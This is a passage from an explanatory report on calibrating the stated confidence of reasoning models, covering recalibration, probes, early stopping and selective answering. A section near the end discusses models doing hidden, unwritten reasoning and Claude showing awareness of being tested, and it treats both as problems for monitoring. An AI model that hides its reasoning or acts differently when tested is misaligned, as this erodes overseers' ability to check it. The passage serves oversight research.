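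A flaw in a trace can be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. In the example above, a persuasive trace raises the chance that the answer is right from 60% to 69%. But only 10% of right answers have an unpersuasive trace, compared with 40% of wrong ones, so an unpersuasive trace lowers the chance to 27%.

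## How can confidence after long reasoning be corrected?

The simplest correction uses a model's past answers to measure how often it is right at a given stated confidence. Someone who can read the model's internal activity can instead train a probe to estimate whether a particular answer is right. Someone with access only to the text can have the model explore other answers before it states a confidence. Unlike the calibrated rewards described earlier, these methods don't retrain the model. They tend to work less well on unfamiliar questions and often miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

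### A separate correction for each thinking budget

Recalibration replaces the confidence a model states with the accuracy it has had at that confidence. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $b$ the thinking budget, the corrected value is

$$g_b(c) = P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{budget} = b).$$

The reasoning budget matters because a model can state the same confidence at two budgets but be less accurate at one of them. In an invented example, a model's answers at 90% confidence are right 80% of the time at a short budget and 70% of the time at a long one. The table shows how three corrections change a stated confidence of 90%.

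| Correction learned from | After a short budget | After a long budget |
|---|---|---|
| Short-budget answers | 80% (accurate) | 80% (10 points too high) |
| Long-budget answers | 70% (10 points too low) | 70% (accurate) |
| Both, in equal numbers | 75% (5 points too low) | 75% (5 points too high) |

The pooled correction is wrong at both budgets, yet it would pass a test on the same mixture of answers, because 75% of them are right. One therefore has to measure calibration error separately at each budget. The long budget isn't necessarily worse, since the model may reach 90% confidence on many more questions and get more of them right.

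A correction table needs enough answers at every confidence level. Temperature scaling needs fewer, because it fits a single number $T_b$ for each budget:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T_b}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the original confidence $p$ towards 50%. In the example, a temperature of about 1.6 turns 90% into 80%, and about 2.6 turns it into 70%. *ThinkJev* (2026) applies temperature scaling to a model that can decide at once or after thinking. It fits one temperature for answers given without thinking, one for each checkpoint along the chain of thought, and one for the final answer.

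Temperature scaling leaves a confidence of exactly 100% unchanged at any temperature. A lookup table could replace stated confidence with measured accuracy. GPT-4o stated 100% confidence in every answer on Pawitan and Holmes's logic test and got 62% right, so the table would change every 100% to 62%, which still wouldn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

Both corrections require the work of grading past answers, but neither adds noticeable computation when the model answers. If 100 answers given with 90% confidence were graded for each budget, the standard errors of the two accuracies in the example would be 4.0 and 4.6 points, too large to detect a ten-point difference reliably. Grading 400 answers for each budget would halve the standard errors.

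The records also have to match what the confidence refers to. *CALIBER* argues for comparing confidence stated before reasoning with the model's success rate on the question, and confidence stated afterwards with whether that particular answer is correct. A correction learned from one kind of confidence doesn't apply to the other.

The necessary correction can be very large. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time, but no model's ranges contained it more than 44% of the time at any effort level. Models that don't reason were about as overconfident, so long reasoning did not cause the problem. Four of the nine reasoning models performed significantly differently at different effort levels, but not all in the same direction, so more effort doesn't necessarily call for a larger correction.

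Conformal recalibration is a common remedy for ranges that are too narrow. It uses past errors to decide how much to widen new ranges. If past ranges needed to be four times as wide, around the same midpoints, to contain 95% of the true values, the method makes new ranges four times as wide.

Widening the ranges works only if new questions resemble those used to decide how much to widen them. The models in the same paper systematically underestimated health statistics, so ranges widened to suit other topics could still be too low. Corrections to stated confidence have the same weakness. One learned from R1-Distill-Qwen's answers on TriviaQA would almost certainly leave the model far too confident on the much harder questions in SimpleQA.

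### Probes for correctness

A probe can distinguish between two answers that have the same stated confidence. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six open reasoning models. They split each trace where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" introduced a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified and graded each part's answer. The probe learned to predict that grade from the model's activity at the end of the part.

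On new problems from the same dataset, the probes had an ECE between 0.01 and 0.14. The paper's text reports an ECE below 0.1, but six of the 24 values are 0.10 or higher. The next table shows how probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B performed on other datasets. GSM8K, MATH and AIME are sets of mathematics problems, listed from easiest to hardest, and KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Trained on | GSM8K: AUROC, ECE | MATH: AUROC, ECE | AIME: AUROC, ECE | KnowLogic: AUROC, ECE |
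|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but were badly calibrated on AIME, whereas a probe trained on AIME itself had an ECE of 0.10. The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers about as well as AIME's own probe (0.81 against 0.80), but its probabilities were off by 31 points on average. Recalibrating it on a few graded AIME answers might correct most of that error. Recalibration couldn't help the GSM8K probe on logic puzzles, because its ranking there was barely better than chance, even though its ECE was only 0.10. The AIME figures are rough because they come from only 30 problems.

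Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to stop the reasoning early. On MATH problems, stopping R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer the probe scored above 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and didn't change accuracy. Stopping early also prevents further checking from raising the model's stated confidence without new evidence.

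A probe takes very little computation to run, but it requires access to the model's internal activity and a set of graded answers to train on. Each model also needs its own probe.

### Stopping when the reasoning adds nothing new

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, look for the point where further thinking no longer produces anything new. They picture the reasoning as a tree that starts at the question. Each step either adds a branch or goes back over existing ones, and the model can stop once the tree has stopped growing. Since nobody can observe this tree directly, they tried three ways of estimating from the model's activity whether it should stop:

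- A correctness probe estimates whether the model would be right if it answered now.
- A consistency probe estimates whether it would give the same answer now as after its full budget.
- A novelty measure estimates whether the current step attempts an answer without adding new information.

To decide how high a reading must be before the model stops, they use a statistical method called Learn then Test. They start with the most cautious threshold and relax it step by step, checking each one on a set of calibration problems. They keep the last threshold whose risk is convincingly below an acceptable level $\delta$. The guarantee is

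$$P\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R] \le \delta\bigr) \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $R$ is the risk from stopping early, $\epsilon$ is the allowed chance of choosing a bad threshold, and the outer probability is over the draw of calibration problems.

In a simplified version, $R$ is 1 if the early answer differs from the full-budget answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 450 calibration problems and $\delta$ is 0.1. A threshold exactly at the limit would produce 45 differences on average. A threshold that produces 30 passes at $\epsilon = 0.05$, because one at the limit would produce 30 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A threshold that produces 38 fails, because one at the limit would produce 38 or fewer about 15% of the time.

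Wu and colleagues divided 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions into 500 for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. On the test questions, the method saved up to 60% of thinking tokens while preserving accuracy. It saved up to 20% on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, though on MATH-500 it was no more efficient than a fixed token limit. The guarantee doesn't formally cover these three datasets, because it requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions, but the consistency probe generally stayed within the chosen error rates. The correctness probe was overconfident, which the researchers attribute to problems the model can't solve however many tokens it uses.

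The consistency probe's guarantee covers only agreement with the model's final answer, which may be wrong. In one published example, the probe's reading was 0.717 when the model first reached its answer, fell to 0.479 while the model rechecked it, and rose to 0.985 when the model reached it again. That answer was right, but an accurate consistency probe should give an equally high reading for a wrong answer that the model will keep, so an overseer shouldn't treat the reading as the probability that the answer is correct.

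### Exploring alternatives before stating a confidence

Researchers can make a model consider several answers before it states its confidence, even without access to its internal activity. Podolak and Verma did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by adding "Wait," whenever the model finished before a fixed reasoning budget ran out. Their prompt also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned.

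After about 220 tokens of reasoning, stated confidence ranked answers to factual questions nearly as well as sampling did. On mathematics questions, this took about 3,500 tokens. With equal compute, reasoning also gave more right answers (55% against 37% over all 270 questions), because the ten sampled answers were short and written without chain of thought. The two methods therefore ranked different sets of answers, so their AUROCs are not strictly comparable.

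Exploration made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the model remained overconfident. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Stated confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. Average confidence was therefore about 89%, or 26 points above accuracy, so anyone using it as a probability would still have to recalibrate it.

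Podolak and Verma then gave the traces to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers each trace had considered and estimated which one would be final. Unlike the second readers discussed earlier, it didn't have to judge whether the answer was right. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the uncertainty in its estimates ranked answers about as well as the original model's stated confidence (AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851). Podolak and Verma conclude that the original model has no hidden estimate of its own certainty and has to write out alternatives to get one.

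A model may have useful information about its accuracy even if its stated confidence is poor. Zhang and colleagues probed the same model and got an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME, though they read its activity after it had done some reasoning. Yax and colleagues trained models to predict their own accuracy on new topics without any chain of thought. GPT-4o-mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions itself, which could have influenced its estimates.

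This method needs no graded answers, so unlike a probe, it doesn't depend on new questions resembling old ones. But the evidence comes from one model and 270 questions. Yoon and colleagues found that adding "Wait," didn't reliably improve calibration, so forcing the model to write more may help only when it hasn't yet considered the alternatives.

### Declining to answer below a threshold

Confidence estimates also allow selective answering, in which a model answers only when its estimated confidence is above a threshold. The best threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, as in the test rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. Longer reasoning changes both which answers pass the threshold and how often those answers are right.

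Suppose the model in the invented example receives 100 questions, answers only when it states 90% confidence, and earns one point for each right answer.

| | Short budget | Long budget |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass | 40 | 70 |
| Right and wrong | 32 and 8 | 49 and 21 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 24 | 28 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 8 | −14 |

A long reasoning budget gives better results when the penalty for wrong answers is small and worse results when it is large. Recalibration would prevent the loss under a large penalty. When a wrong answer loses three points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Answers given with 90% confidence after long reasoning are right only 70% of the time, so the model should decline those questions.

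Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) conclude in *Is That Your Final Answer?* that more test-time compute improves selective question answering, where a model answers only if its confidence passes a threshold. Longer reasoning can raise more right answers above the threshold, but it can also raise wrong ones, as it did for gpt-oss-20b on obscure factual questions. Thresholds on token probability are especially risky after a chain of thought, because nearly every answer may pass.

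Declining to answer when confidence is below a threshold takes almost no computation, but users lose any right answers that fall below it. *ThinkJev* offers a compromise in which the model thinks before deciding whether to answer if its confidence in an immediate answer is low. It uses separate temperatures to put confidence with and without thinking on a common scale. On unfamiliar questions, the threshold will be unreliable if the confidence estimates are inaccurate.

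### Translating internal activity into text

Exploration helps an overseer only if the model writes down what it considers. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team is worried about models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

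One alternative is to translate the model's activity into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two more copies of the model. The first describes an activation (the list of numbers inside the model at one point) in writing, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although the descriptions did become more informative as training went on (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

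These translations can reveal things the trace omits. On 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, they indicated that Claude was aware of being tested. In principle, they could also reveal a rival answer or a doubt that the model never wrote down. But Anthropic tested the method on hidden motives and awareness of tests, not on whether it can detect unjustified confidence. A translation that mentions doubt also doesn't give a probability, so researchers would still need graded answers to find out how often such doubt accompanies an error.

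The descriptions can be wrong, too. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the original text. Errors like that are easy to check, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to detect, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The descriptions also take a lot of compute, because each activation requires hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens each, describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token trace would take three million tokens.

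Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey cautions that the team's methods for inspecting activity are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Mistakes the model makes every time

Recalibration can make confidence accurate on average without identifying which answers are wrong. If it lowers 90% to 80%, it does so both for correct answers and for mistakes the model would repeat in every sample. A system that uses the recalibrated confidence to decide which answers to give would therefore accept or decline these correct and incorrect answers together.

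Exploring alternatives helps only if the right answer is among them and the model seriously considers it. If Qwen3-14B never considers Glasgow, comparing York with Liverpool and Edinburgh may lower its confidence in York, or raise it once the model has ruled the other two out. Translations of its activity might also show only York, because the false memory is inside the model as well as in its text. Stopping early saves the computation spent repeating the mistake but leaves the answer unchanged.

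Probes have a better chance because they learn from graded answers and can detect signs that a type of question often misleads the model. The evidence so far is modest. Xi and colleagues' probe still gave high readings when Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option every time. Zhang and colleagues' figures pool answers from many problems, so some of their probes' success may come from separating easy problems from hard ones.

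Hiremath and Hiremath recommend comparing a model's stated confidence with agreement across different models. This can reveal an error specific to one model, but models often give the same wrong answers. Outside evidence, such as a search or a test of finished code, can reveal errors that every model makes.
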